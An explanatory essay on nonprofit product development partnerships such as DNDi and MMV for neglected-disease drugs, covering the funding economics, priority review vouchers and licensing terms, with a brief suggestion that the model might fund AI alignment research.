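# Product development partnerships for neglected diseases: a nonprofit alternative to venture funding and a possible template for AI alignment

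## Diseases without a market and the partnerships created for them

A product development partnership is a nonprofit organisation that develops drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests for neglected diseases, which mainly affect poor people. Governments and foundations donate most of its money, and outside companies and research institutes carry out most of the work. Well-known examples are the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) and the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI). They were founded because drug companies were bringing out very little for these diseases, which offer too little revenue to justify commercial research.

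The usual measure of that shortage comes from Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues (2002). In *Drug Development For Neglected Diseases*, they searched the medical literature and the databases of the American and European regulators for every new chemical entity (a drug whose active molecule no regulator has approved before) that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Of the 1,393 they found, thirteen were for tropical diseases and three for tuberculosis, together 1.1% of the total. The same diseases accounted for 11.4% of the world's disease burden (later papers round this up to 12%), measured in disability-adjusted life-years, or years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Worldwide drug sales came to about $3 for each healthy year lost to tropical diseases and $283 for each one lost to heart and circulatory disease.

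The often-repeated count of 16 is disputed. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, used the same method and counted 32. They also found that five of the original 16 did not belong to the period. The 2002 list includes two drugs for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in Latin America, but Sullivan (2025), in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, dates their first registration to 1965 and 1971, which would put them before the period. A second count was useful because Trouiller and colleagues belonged to the working group that was then planning DNDi. Doubling the number raises neglected diseases' share of new drugs to a little over 2%, still far below their share of the disease burden.

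Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues, several of whom worked at DNDi, extended the count to the next twelve years in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)* (2013). Of 850 new products, 37 (4%) were for neglected diseases, though these diseases made up about 11% of the disease burden. Most of the 37 were new uses, formulations or combinations of old drugs, and eight were vaccines or other biological products. Only four of the 336 new chemical entities were for neglected diseases, three for malaria and one for diarrhoeal disease. None was for tuberculosis or any of the 17 conditions on the World Health Organization's list of neglected tropical diseases.

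The two studies used different lists of diseases, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Still, four new molecules in twelve years is, if anything, a slower rate than sixteen in twenty-five. This is weak evidence about the partnerships, because most of them were only a few years old. In *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access* (2019), a review of its own methods, DNDi allows three to five years for reworking an existing drug and six to fifteen for developing a completely new one, so most products from the first decade were bound to be reworked drugs. New molecules have stayed scarce since. Sullivan, who works at a nonprofit drug developer, counts 13 American approvals for neglected tropical diseases, malaria and tuberculosis since 2008.

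### From laboratory to patient

A new drug usually starts with basic research on the disease. Biologists look for a target, often a protein that the parasite or bacterium needs to survive, and chemists test large collections of compounds for any that act on it. A compound that works well enough to develop further is called a lead. DNDi and its partners had screened more than four million compounds by 2019.

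In preclinical research, chemists alter the lead to make it stronger, more stable and easier for the body to absorb, while toxicologists test it in cells and animals. If the results are good enough, human trials begin. Phase I trials give the compound to a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy ones, to check its safety and see how the body handles it. Phase II trials give it to the first sizable group of patients to look for signs that it works and settle on a dose. Phase III trials compare it with the existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients. Most candidates fail at one of these stages. Meanwhile, engineers work out how to manufacture the drug in quantity. The developer then submits all the data to a regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

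Getting from early trials to approval takes seven to eight years, according to *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* (Malan, Lasseur and colleagues, 2024). Clinical development has been slower for neglected diseases. Trouiller and colleagues cite American averages from the 1990s of 8.8 years for these diseases and 5.4 years for others, and they attribute the difference to limited funding.

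After approval, the drug can still take years to reach a clinic in rural Congo. Sullivan lists the steps that may have to follow: a World Health Organization (WHO) quality review called prequalification, a place on the WHO's list of essential medicines, a change in treatment guidelines, separate approval in each country, a supply chain, and sometimes further trials.

DNDi identifies three points at which work on neglected diseases tends to stop:

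- A laboratory publishes a finding and nobody begins preclinical research on it. Trouiller and colleagues give the example of the parasites behind leishmaniasis and sleeping sickness. Scientists had published more on their biology than on that of any other parasite, and almost no products had come of it.
- A company has a validated candidate but decides, for strategic reasons, not to take it into trials.
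- A drug exists, but patients cannot get it because nobody has registered it in their country or nobody makes it, or because it costs too much or does not suit local conditions.

Ordinary research grants help most with the science that comes before the first of these points. The public sector had contributed to all 16 drugs in the 2002 count, but Trouiller and colleagues found no case in which a public body had itself taken a drug for a neglected disease through to registration. Someone had to take responsibility for the middle and final stages of development, and companies mostly declined to do so for these diseases. Of the 11 companies that replied to a survey of the 20 largest drug companies around 2001, eight had spent nothing in the previous year on sleeping sickness, Chagas disease or leishmaniasis.

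### The partnerships

Before the 1990s, public bodies and companies had worked together on single drugs. The malaria drug mefloquine, for example, came out of a US Army research institute, which then developed it with industry and a WHO programme. In the 1990s a new kind of organisation appeared, with permanent standing, its own staff and a portfolio of projects. *Exploring product development partnerships for neglected diseases*, by Muñoz, Visentin and colleagues, defines these partnerships as self-governing, private nonprofit research and development organisations, which distinguishes them from government agencies and one-off contracts. WHO's *Product Development Partnerships (PDPs)* adds that they typically run on public and philanthropic money and aim to provide access to products as well as develop them. Some do most of their research in house, while others have few or no laboratories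 and coordinate the work of contractors and partner companies.

Woo and Helble report in *Enabling product development partnerships to bring forward the next generation* that at least 25 partnerships were operating by 2004. Companies join for various reasons. In half of the partnerships' projects, the industry partner was a multinational that expected neither profit nor loss. Most of the rest involved small firms that saw some commercial prospect in a neglected disease.

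IAVI, the oldest of the three, began with a conference on HIV vaccines that the Rockefeller Foundation held in Bellagio, Italy, in 1994, and it opened in 1996. According to So and colleagues, the participants had in mind a small secretariat with a limited lifespan and a budget of about $160 million a year. Nearly thirty years later, IAVI was still operating and had added tuberculosis, Marburg virus, Sudan Ebola virus and COVID-19 to its work on HIV.

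Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) was created in response to drug-resistant malaria. In the 1990s the parasite became resistant to chloroquine, then the cheapest and most widely used treatment, and deaths more than doubled to over a million a year, as Health Policy Watch's *Can we win the malaria arms race* recounts. MMV opened on 3 November 1999 with $4 million in seed money, according to Devex's *Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV)*.

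Malaria and tuberculosis worried rich countries and offered some prospect of sales. Trouiller and colleagues doubted that partnerships would form as readily for diseases with neither advantage, such as sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis. DNDi was founded to address this problem. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières set aside part of its 1999 Nobel Peace Prize money to explore a nonprofit way of developing drugs, and in 2003 it founded DNDi with five public research bodies and ministries. DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) lists its founding capital as 50,000 Swiss francs.

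All three have since grown a good deal. DNDi spent EUR 52.9 million in 2025. MMV received $2.3 billion between 2000 and 2023, or roughly $100 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Investment in Malaria Venture Yields 13x Health Benefits*.

| Partnership | Founders or first backers | Target | Product type | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAVI (1996) | Grew out of a Rockefeller Foundation conference | HIV; later also tuberculosis, Ebola and others | Vaccines | More than 170 staff in 2023, according to So and colleagues |
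| MMV (1999) | Swiss, British and Dutch governments, World Bank, Rockefeller Foundation | Malaria | Drugs | 19 medicines brought to market, according to Health Policy Watch |
| DNDi (2003) | Médecins Sans Frontières, Institut Pasteur, Malaysia's health ministry, and research bodies in India, Brazil and Kenya | Sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis, Chagas disease and others | Drugs | DNDi reports 32 projects in development and 14 in the access phase in 2025 |

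Cohen and colleagues offer an early sign that this kind of organisation mattered. Public-private partnerships, a somewhat looser category, paid for the clinical development of 7 of the 46 neglected-disease products approved between 1975 and 1999, and 12 of the 26 approved between 2000 and May 2009. The numbers are small, and some of the products might have found another sponsor.

### Venture funds and public goods

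Trouiller and colleagues described MMV as following a "social venture capital model", a comparison that is useful but limited. A venture fund raises money from investors such as pension funds and university endowments, usually for about ten years. Its managers buy equity, or part ownership, in young companies with little or no revenue, and they expect many of these companies to fail. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 companies, and twelve fail while six only return the money invested. To triple its original $100 million, the fund needs $270 million from the remaining two. It collects that money when it sells its shares, known as the exit, either to a larger company that buys the business or on the stock market after the company goes public.

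When venture investors sell a pharmaceutical company, the buyer is often a big drug company that wants the future sales. Sullivan puts venture investment in the industry at about $24 billion in 2024. Spending from all sources on neglected-disease research was about $4 billion in 2023, including $2.9 billion for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A drug for sleeping sickness has hardly any future sales, so a fund that backed such drugs would not get its two big winners. MMV kept the portfolio of risky projects and the businesslike management, but did not seek a return for investors.

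The donors fund what is partly a public good, which economists define as something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. The knowledge behind a drug fully meets the first condition. Once trials have shown that a tablet cures sleeping sickness, a doctor in Kinshasa can act on the result without preventing a doctor in Kampala from doing the same. Whether the knowledge meets the second condition depends on the developer, which can keep its trial data secret and use a patent to stop others from making the molecule for a number of years. It becomes fully a public good only when its owner publishes the data and lets others manufacture the drug.

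DNDi says it wants to develop drugs "as public goods wherever and whenever possible". Strictly, the term can apply only to the recipe for a drug, the evidence behind it and the right to use them. A pill is not a public good, because only one patient can swallow it and a pharmacist can easily refuse it to someone without money. In practice, donors pay for the research once, however many people are ill, but somebody has to keep buying the pills for as long as the disease lasts.

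### Two questions

MMV has been running for 27 years and DNDi for 23, which is long enough to ask whether partnerships have produced treatments that would not otherwise exist, what those treatments cost, and how far ahead an organisation funded by donations can plan.

The other question is whether the same model could supply alignment research that has no paying customer. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, without harmful aims of their own. Some of this work produces knowledge of the kind just described. Every developer could use a published method for detecting that an AI system is hiding what it does, so each might prefer that somebody else pay for it. But unlike people with sleeping sickness, who have almost no money, the leading AI companies have a great deal, so the case for a partnership depends on which alignment work those companies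 would leave undone.

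## The economic case for grants instead of equity

Investors can accept a high failure rate if the successes pay for the failures and the years of waiting. A hypothetical drug project, with illustrative figures, shows how much one success would have to earn.

### What investors would need

Suppose a company spends $7.5 million at the end of each of eight years, $60 million in all, on a drug with a 20% chance of reaching the market. If the drug succeeds, the company sells it for ten years, until the patent runs out and competitors copy it. The investors require a return of 15% a year, called the cost of capital, for tying up their money in a risky project.

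By the end of year eight, the first $7.5 million has been at work for seven years, so the investors want $20 million for it. The last instalment has only just gone in and still counts as $7.5 million. All eight together come to:

$7.5 million × (1.15⁸ − 1) ÷ 0.15 ≈ $103 million

Only one project in five succeeds, so each success must pay for five projects:

$103 million ÷ 0.20 ≈ $515 million

The drug earns this money slowly. At 15% a year, a dollar of profit that arrives one year after launch is worth 87 cents at launch, and a dollar that arrives after ten years is worth 25 cents. Ten yearly payments of a dollar are worth $5.02 in all. The drug must therefore earn:

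$515 million ÷ 5.02 ≈ $103 million a year

(The figure of $103 million turns up twice by coincidence, because the sum multiplies by 5 and then divides by almost exactly 5.)

Profit here means revenue minus the cost of making and distributing the drug. If 1,000 people a year need the drug, the company must make over $100,000 in profit from each of them. Sleeping sickness has patient numbers on this scale, with 1,447 new cases in a year according to WHO figures from July 2018, cited in a press release archived by CapEdge. With a million patients a year, the company would need $103 from each. That is still about 8% of the average annual income of $1,270 that *Innovation and Access to Medicines for Neglected Populations* (Moon, Bermudez and 't Hoen, 2012) gives for low- and lower-middle-income countries.

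The example assumes that all four failures run for the full eight years, which raises the revenue the drug must earn. In practice, developers stop many failures sooner. If the four failures ended after four years, the drug would still have to earn $73 million a year, or $73,000 per patient.

### The same project with grants

Donors who fund five such projects also spend $300 million for each success, but they ask for nothing back, so the product's price has to cover only manufacture and distribution.

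| | Investors, failures run eight years | Investors, failures stop after four | Donors, failures run eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per successful drug | $300 million | $180 million | $300 million |
| Value the drug must have at launch | $515 million | $365 million | None |
| Profit needed each year | $103 million | $73 million | None |
| Charge per patient above manufacture and distribution | $103,000 | $73,000 | None |

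Some drugs for neglected diseases are very cheap to make. Weber, Hargan-Calvopiña and colleagues (2019), in *WIPO Re:Search*, cite an estimate of $0.16 per patient a year for praziquantel, the standard drug for the parasitic worm disease schistosomiasis. But Merck KGaA developed praziquantel in the 1970s, and a new drug may cost more to make.

The money has to be a grant because even an investor who gave up all profit would need to recover the original investment. Recovering $300 million over ten years without interest would take $30 million a year, or $30,000 from each of 1,000 patients.

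Health policy specialists call this arrangement delinkage. Somebody pays for the research up front, so the price of the product doesn't have to cover it. A patent links price to research cost by letting the company charge enough to repay its research. Moon and colleagues explain one merit of patents. If every country can use medical knowledge that another has paid for, each is tempted to leave the paying to others, and the world does too little research. Patent rules that apply everywhere make buyers everywhere contribute. But they also allow a company to charge the same price in India as in the United States, and average incomes in rich countries were about thirty times those in poorer ones.

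Delinkage removes the price barrier but brings back the free-rider problem, since a government that gives nothing to DNDi can still use its drugs. Moon and colleagues therefore argued for a treaty that would oblige governments to contribute according to their means. A partnership cannot compel governments to contribute, so it depends on those that choose to.

### The cost of donated money

Grants take the investors' return out of the price, but tying up donors' money for years still has a cost. A foundation that pays for a trial gives up what the money would have earned in its endowment, and a government could have bought mosquito nets or repaid debt instead. If donors could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the eight instalments in the example would have grown to $72 million. Counting that lost return, each success costs donors $358 million, about a fifth more than the $300 million they spent.

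Partnerships' cost figures usually leave out the cost of capital, which makes them look lower. *A Breakthrough in R&D for Neglected Diseases* (Moran, 2005), which favoured partnerships, acknowledged that their low costs were partly due to this omission and to in-kind contributions (staff time, compounds or facilities that partners give instead of money). The best-known industry estimate of the time, from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, was $802 million per new drug, of which $403 million was spending and the rest was the cost of capital. The $802 million total is therefore not comparable with a partnership's spending alone.

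One reply is that donors can reasonably use a lower rate than investors. Part of the investors' 15% compensates them for risk and for holding shares that they cannot easily sell, whereas a government that funds hundreds of projects loses little when one fails. This justifies a lower rate, but hardly zero, since taxpayers bear risk even if nobody compensates them for it. A better reply is that the objection concerns efficiency. A fair comparison between a partnership and a company has to include some cost of capital for both, but delinkage is about who pays that cost, and including it does not mean that a patient in Congo should pay it.

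Donors also have to guess what patients want and how badly they want it, whereas a company learns this from prices and sales. For neglected diseases, however, prices mostly reflect income. Moran's team rated 13 drugs that companies had developed for these diseases on their own and found only one, the worm treatment albendazole, both widely accessible and useful in poor countries. Most of the others cost too much or did not suit the patients, for instance because they required an intravenous drip. Of eight projects that companies had run jointly with a WHO research programme, three had a major effect on health. The samples are small and the ratings are the team's own, but they suggest that market signals were a poor guide.

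Partnerships instead agree on a written specification, called a target product profile, before development begins. It states what the product must do, for whom and at what price. The profile helps with the design of a drug but doesn't settle which diseases deserve funding, and donors can distribute money as unevenly as the market does. Ravelo (2025), in *Can innovative models close financing gaps for neglected disease R&D?*, reports that leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that kills nearly 60,000 people a year, received 0.1% of the world's neglected-disease research funding in 2023.

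Grants also remove the investor's motive to stop bad projects, and this objection is harder to answer. Investors who doubt a candidate want to save their remaining money, but a partnership's staff have none of their own at stake, and some of their jobs may depend on the project. Moran counts selecting and ending projects among the main functions of partnerships. A limited budget gives managers a reason to end failing projects, because the money could go to a better candidate. But this pressure works only if they have several good candidates and donors let them move money between projects.

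### Paying for work or for results

Grants are a form of push funding, which pays for research while it is under way, whereas pull funding rewards a finished product. Duke University (2022) lists four kinds of pull funding. An advance market commitment guarantees the developer a price for a set volume. A market entry reward, or prize, pays a lump sum on approval. The other two are a longer period without competitors and the priority review voucher, a tradeable right to faster regulatory review.

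Pull funding appeals to governments because they pay nothing for failures and don't have to guess which laboratory will succeed. But the developer has to raise money in the meantime from investors who expect a 15% return. In the example, a prize would have to be $515 million on the day of approval, compared with $358 million for the grants, counting the donors' own 5%. The extra $157 million buys the investors' judgement and insurance against failure. It would be worth paying if that judgement raised the success rate enough. The two methods would cost the same if grant-funded projects succeeded only 14% of the time and investor-funded projects still succeeded 20% of the time.

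A sponsor also has to set the reward years ahead. If it is too small, nobody starts work, and if it is too large, the sponsor overpays. An advance market commitment needs a demand forecast as well. Donors have used one to bring forward pneumococcal vaccines adapted to poor countries, a product for which a sponsor can plan on large volumes. According to Ravelo, a study by the investor network AVPN, the Wellcome Trust and Access Partnership recommended such a commitment for dengue drugs but partnerships for leptospirosis, because nobody can yet forecast demand for leptospirosis products with much confidence.

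Moran's more basic complaint about pull funding was that a large reward might pay multinationals for work they were already doing. Governments were designing incentives of a billion dollars or more to attract these companies, which look for peak sales of around $500 million a year. Yet 63 drug projects for neglected diseases were under way at the end of 2004, largely without new government incentives. Multinationals took part in half of them for reasons other than profit, such as their reputations. The count covers only one point in time, though, and private philanthropy was then paying for 80% of the partnerships' drug development.

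### The priority review voucher

Congress created the voucher in 2007, following a proposal by David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeff Moe, according to a Duke University page that Ridley maintains. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a listed tropical disease, it can give the developer a voucher. The holder can sell the voucher or use it for any later drug, which the FDA then aims to review in six months instead of ten. The later drug must meet the same standard of evidence as it would without a voucher. The FDA charges a fee for using the voucher, set at $1,962,472 for fiscal year 2026.

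Four months are worth a great deal to the owner of a best-selling drug because, according to Ridley, the company collects its revenue sooner, sells the drug for longer before the patent expires, and gains ground on competitors. The price of a voucher therefore depends on the market for drugs such as cancer or diabetes treatments. Ridley and Stephane Régnier calculated that a price of $320 million would make sense for a drug with US sales of $1.25 billion in its fifth year, according to RAPS's *Researchers Urge Caution on Expanding Priority Review*.

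GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), from the audit office of the US Congress, found that priority review vouchers sold for between $67.5 million and $350 million, and for between $80 million and $130 million from February 2017 to 2019. In November 2026 the German company BioNTech agreed to pay $205 million for one, according to trend's *BioNTech zahlt 205 Mio. Dollar für US-Zulassungsprüfung* (2026).

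Critics have long warned that too many vouchers would push the price down. Congress added vouchers for rare childhood diseases in 2012 and for defences against biological, chemical and nuclear threats in 2016. By September 2019, only 10 of the 31 vouchers the FDA had awarded were for tropical diseases. The childhood programme lapsed in late 2024, and Congress restored it on 3 February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). BioNTech's purchase suggests that the renewed supply has not yet lowered prices.

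Even $205 million is only 40% of the $515 million that investors would need in the example, so a voucher alone would not persuade them to start. But if a project were two years and $15 million from approval, with a 60% chance of success, investors would need only about $27 million per success, and a voucher would repay them several times over.

GAO cites a 2017 study that found no increase in the number of tropical disease drugs entering clinical trials after the voucher programme began, though the study did not examine whether vouchers helped drugs through the later stages. The best case for the voucher comes from late-stage development. Moxidectin, a drug for river blindness, had sat unused at a manufacturer until the nonprofit Medicines Development for Global Health took it on. An investment fund provided $10 million to complete its registration, and the nonprofit's chief executive told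 Ridley that the voucher's value had attracted the finance. All seven developers that GAO consulted said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal, and developers have an interest in keeping the programme.

The voucher rewards American approval, even if patients elsewhere already have the drug. The first one went to Novartis in April 2009 for the malaria treatment Coartem, which Moran had described four years earlier as already helping children in Africa. Paladin received a voucher in 2014 for the leishmaniasis drug miltefosine, although Moran names another company, Zentaris, as the drug's developer. The drug company Gilead bought that voucher later that year for $125 million. The rules now require at least one new clinical study, but they still do not oblige the winner to supply the drug to poor countries at an affordable price. Some people GAO interviewed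 wanted developers to submit an access plan, while others doubted that the FDA could enforce one.

DNDi has benefited from two vouchers. It received $7.5 million from the one for benznidazole, a decades-old drug for Chagas disease, according to its *2022 Financial Report*. It received more from the voucher for fexinidazole, a sleeping sickness pill it developed with the French company Sanofi. The European Medicines Agency endorsed the pill at the end of 2018, and DNDi received the voucher when the FDA approved it in July 2021 (Sanofi, 2021). The partners agreed to share the benefits, and Sanofi committed to supplying the drug free through the WHO, which the voucher law did not require.

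DNDi valued its share at EUR 39 million. It received EUR 10 million in 2022, spent EUR 5 million that year and assigned the other EUR 34 million of its share to a reserve for long-term investment. The final payment, EUR 28.3 million, arrived in February 2025, according to DNDi's accounts. The share equals about 70% of the EUR 55 million that DNDi had spent developing fexinidazole. Donors had to provide that money years earlier, before anyone knew whether the drug would work.

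## How a partnership chooses, runs and stops projects

Partnerships choose and control their projects through written specifications, outside scientists and contracts. DNDi and MMV publish many of their rules, but these are better evidence of what the two organisations intend to do than of what they actually do.

### Writing the specification

A project starts with a target product profile. A DNDi profile specifies the disease, the type of patient, how well the drug must work and which side effects are acceptable. It also covers how patients will take the drug and for how long, whether it needs refrigeration, and what it may cost. DNDi writes these profiles with doctors and disease-programme managers from affected countries, the WHO and, where possible, patients' representatives. Drug companies write such profiles too, but theirs describe products customers will pay for, while DNDi starts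 from what a rural clinic can store and a health ministry can afford.

MMV also writes target candidate profiles, which set out what a single molecule must do. Malaria medicines usually combine two or more molecules to slow the spread of resistance, so none of them has to meet the whole product profile alone.

*Information required for submission of Letter of Interest (LOI)*, the instructions for MMV's 2026 call for drug discovery projects, lists MMV's current goals for new drugs. A treatment should work in a single oral dose, while today's standard treatment takes three days. A preventive drug should be a monthly pill or an injection that lasts three to six months. Any new drug must also be cheap to make and work against all known resistant strains.

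### Getting into the portfolio

Suppose a university team had a family of compounds that killed malaria parasites in the laboratory. To enter the 2026 call, the team had to send MMV a three-page letter by 27 February. The letter had to include its data, the chemical structures, the project's main weaknesses, dated milestones and a first-year budget. MMV scheduled a first assessment by its own staff and outside experts, including members of its Expert Scientific Advisory Committee, for March. Shortlisted teams would then write a full proposal and discuss it with the reviewers in July.

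MMV looks for compounds that halve the growth of blood-stage parasites at a concentration below 100 nanomolar. It gives priority to those that leave no surviving parasites after 60 days of laboratory exposure, a test of how easily the parasite becomes resistant, and to those with mechanisms that its portfolio lacks. The team must also have a realistic chance of producing an advanced lead in 2028 and showing by 2032 that it works. If MMV selects the project, it joins the portfolio once both sides sign a legal agreement. MMV pays no overheads, so the university has to cover rent and administration.

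The call excludes early screening. DNDi does much of its own screening through the NTD Drug Discovery Booster, which it started in 2015 with eight drug companies. DNDi supplies a "seed" compound that shows some activity against leishmaniasis or Chagas disease, and the companies search their own collections for related compounds. By 2019 the Booster had produced 13 families of active compounds, and six of them had moved on to animal tests.

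At DNDi, a Scientific Advisory Committee of outside experts, independent of the board and management, reviews each project and makes a recommendation, and the board of directors decides. The board includes representatives of the public research bodies and the health ministry that helped to found DNDi, so affected countries have some say in which projects are chosen. Other partnerships have similar committees. At IVCC, which develops insecticides and other products against disease-carrying insects, the committee advises managers on whether projects should start, move to the next stage or end, according to IVCC's *New experts in entomology and in epidemiology*.

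*Independent Review of Medicines for Malaria Venture* (Fairlamb, Bragman and colleagues, 2005) praised MMV's committee for strong technical guidance but found gaps in its knowledge of statistics and clinical trials. These gaps mattered because trials had become MMV's largest financial commitment. The reviewers also found that MMV's small scientific staff relied heavily on the committee's expertise, which made it harder for the committee to act as an independent check. They recommended a larger staff, a standard review procedure, and separate sessions for early research and clinical projects. MMV had over 100 people by 2023 (Tchouatieu, *MMV'S Update*, 2023), so the staffing problem, at least, is probably smaller now.

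Donors also influence the choice of projects. *Product Development Partnerships*, a literature review (Navarro, 2019), reports the criticism that donors set the priorities and that these may differ from the priorities of affected countries. DNDi tries to limit this influence by capping any single donor's share of its budget and by seeking core funding, meaning donations not tied to a particular project.

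### Development without laboratories

DNDi has no laboratories or factories. It plans the research, raises the money and hires or persuades others to do the work, an arrangement known as virtual development. In 2018 its partners had over 1,000 full-time posts devoted to its projects, compared with 215 at DNDi and the Global Antibiotic R&D Partnership, which it was then incubating. DNDi made this count itself, and some of the partners' staff might have worked on the same diseases anyway.

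A university may do a project's chemistry, and a contractor may do its safety tests. For trials, DNDi works with hospitals, health ministries and research institutes in the affected countries. It has helped set up five regional networks for this purpose, including one for leishmaniasis in East Africa. In 2004 it supported the construction of a research and treatment centre at Gondar, Ethiopia. DNDi has about 20 clinical studies under way at any time.

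Some projects have hardly any formal partners. Moran describes how the TB Alliance, a partnership for tuberculosis drugs, took over the compound PA-824, which Chiron did not want to develop fully, and ran the whole project through subcontractors. Others divide the work among several institutions from the start. *Innovative Partnerships for Drug Discovery against Neglected Diseases* (Jakobsen, Wang and Nwaka, 2011) describes a screening project in which the Danish company Novo Nordisk supplied the compounds, a public laboratory in Shanghai tested them, and a WHO programme managed the collaboration.

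MMV also works through outside laboratories, while IAVI has run some of its own, including one for vaccine design in Brooklyn, New York. A permanent laboratory keeps a skilled team together through years of basic research, which suits a disease for which nobody yet knows how to make a vaccine. But the partnership has to pay for the laboratory even when it has no good projects. A virtual organisation can end a contract and hire someone else, but it depends on partners whose priorities may change and who keep much of the practical knowledge of how to make a compound.

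In-kind contributions from industry equalled 12.5% of DNDi's total expenditure over its first 15 years, according to audited figures. Five companies (Sanofi, Eisai, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Cipla) provided 90% of these contributions, so losing even one could leave a large gap.

### Why companies take part

Moran's team found that large and small companies had different motives for taking part in the projects of 2004. Large companies wanted to protect their reputations, because campaigners were criticising them for ignoring poor countries' diseases. They also had ethical reasons and long-term business aims, such as establishing themselves in growing markets or gaining access to skilled researchers who cost less.

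Large companies worked on "no profit–no loss" terms. They concentrated on early research, which costs much less than trials, and agreed to supply any finished drug to poor patients at cost. The partnership paid part of the trial costs and shared the legal risk of testing drugs in children and pregnant women. These terms let a company contribute its chemistry without having to explain a large loss to shareholders.

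Small companies mostly hoped to make money. Zentaris, the developer of miltefosine, told the researchers that a market too small for a big company was large enough for it. Others used work on a neglected disease to learn more about a compound they hoped to sell in rich countries, or to prove that a new technology worked. Contract research organisations, which run trials and laboratory work for a fee, took part in a third of the partnerships' projects. Many small companies needed the partnership to pay all their costs and would probably have stopped without that money.

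Some of the large companies have since pulled back. Moran counted four with formal neglected-disease divisions: GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, AstraZeneca and Sanofi-Aventis. AstraZeneca announced in 2014 that it would close its research site in Bangalore, which had worked on tuberculosis and malaria, and Sanofi transferred its infectious disease research unit to the German company Evotec in 2018. In 2024 Johnson & Johnson ended a Phase II trial of a dengue drug because its research priorities had changed. A company that enters the field for reputation or strategy isn't thereby committed to staying for the decade or more it takes to develop a new drug.

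The priority review voucher has given some large companies an added financial motive. DNDi has criticised the voucher's rules but still calls it important in persuading companies to join projects. When a project might earn a voucher, DNDi and the company negotiate how to split the proceeds in line with what each has invested, including what the company spent before DNDi became involved.

### What the contracts require

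A partnership negotiates a licence, or permission to use a company's patents, before it spends much money on a drug. DNDi uses one standard contract for research up to the end of preclinical work and another for trials, registration, manufacture and distribution. DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- **Use:** DNDi and the company let each other use all the patents and know-how that the product needs, without royalties. The licence to DNDi covers only the diseases named in the contract, so the company can still develop the compound for others.
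- **Manufacturers:** The licence is non-exclusive, which means that other manufacturers can also receive one. DNDi can pass its rights on to new partners.
- **Territory:** Research and manufacture can take place anywhere, and DNDi seeks sales rights wherever patients need the drug, including rich countries. This matters for Chagas disease, which affects an estimated 300,000 people in the United States.
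- **Price:** The company may charge for production, distribution and "a reasonable margin". The later contract can add a maximum price, and its template gives DNDi the right to audit the company's calculation.
- **Trial data:** Neither side may claim regulatory exclusivity, a period in which a regulator bars competitors from relying on the original developer's data.

DNDi's written price rule has become stricter. Its 2019 definition of an affordable price let a company recover research costs it had paid itself, but not those covered by grants. The 2026 definition excludes all research costs, which brings it closer to full delinkage.

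Funders sometimes reserve a march-in right, which lets them bring in another producer if the owner of an invention fails to supply it properly. DNDi's contracts have a similar effect. If a partner company withdraws, charges too much or cannot meet demand, DNDi can continue with another partner, and the company must hand over the necessary know-how. Without that know-how, a new manufacturer with a patent licence might need years to work out how to make the drug reliably.

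DNDi does not always get its preferred terms. It has accepted a few exclusive licences. It agreed to royalties for the first time for ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug. Manufacturers pay the patent owner, Presidio, 4% or 7% of sales in countries where Presidio holds patents. Presidio had more bargaining power than most partners because the compound was ready for Phase III trials when negotiations began. In an agreement with the drug company Abbott, DNDi gave Abbott the first chance to negotiate terms for developing and distributing any resulting drug, according to Bionity's *DNDi and Abbott Expand Partnership to Boost Innovation for Neglected Tropical Diseases*. If Abbott declined, DNDi could look for another partner.

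Partnerships can also license compounds to each other. In 2010 the TB Alliance gave DNDi royalty-free rights to develop a class of its tuberculosis compounds for other neglected diseases. The two organisations called it the first such licence between nonprofit drug developers (Intellectual Property Watch, *TB Alliance And DNDi Team Up To Fight Neglected Diseases*, 2010).

MMV makes more use of patents. Lucard and Fonteilles-Drabek, who wrote on MMV's behalf to a United Nations panel on access to medicines, say its policy changes as a project advances. Early discoveries are open to everyone. For instance, MMV has given researchers a free set of compounds called the Malaria Box on condition that they publish their results. Before the more expensive stages begin, MMV or its partners often apply for patents, and a drug company that joins the project usually owns them. In return, the company accepts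 terms on price and supply.

*IP Management/Tech Transfer Strategies for Improved Global Health* (2009) says that MMV takes the rights it needs for malaria-endemic regions and leaves the rest to the company. The company can therefore sell the same drug at a commercial price to others, such as European travellers.

| | DNDi | MMV |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Puts results in the public domain where it can | Claims no patents on the earliest work |
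| Later patents | Rarely seeks its own; asks for a non-exclusive licence | Company partner usually owns them |
| Rich-country sales | Seeks affordable prices there too, for the target disease | Company keeps markets outside malaria-endemic regions |
| Price | Cost plus a reasonable margin | Price scales agreed in each contract |
| If the company leaves | Full licence and transfer of know-how | Ownership, or an exclusive worldwide licence for malaria |

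Lucard and Fonteilles-Drabek argue that companies would not contribute their skills to a project without clear ownership. They add that nobody had used the patents on MMV-supported drugs to block generic versions, and that MMV could use those patents against unsafe copies. DNDi's experience suggests that many companies will accept non-exclusive terms, at least for diseases with almost no market. Malaria drugs have some paying customers, so exclusive rights are worth more to a company. If MMV holds those rights itself, it has more to offer a replacement partner.

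Neither policy is proof that patients paid a fair price. A template is a starting point for negotiations, and DNDi acknowledges that its signed agreements vary. An audit right has little effect unless DNDi uses it and can move production elsewhere.

### Who can stop a project

At each stage, the partnership compares the results with the profile and decides whether to continue. MMV applies some of its requirements before human trials begin. Its chief executive, Martin Fitchet, told Health Policy Watch that these are "non-negotiables" and that MMV loses many candidates because of them. A compound that kills parasites well can therefore fail because it would be too expensive or too hard to use.

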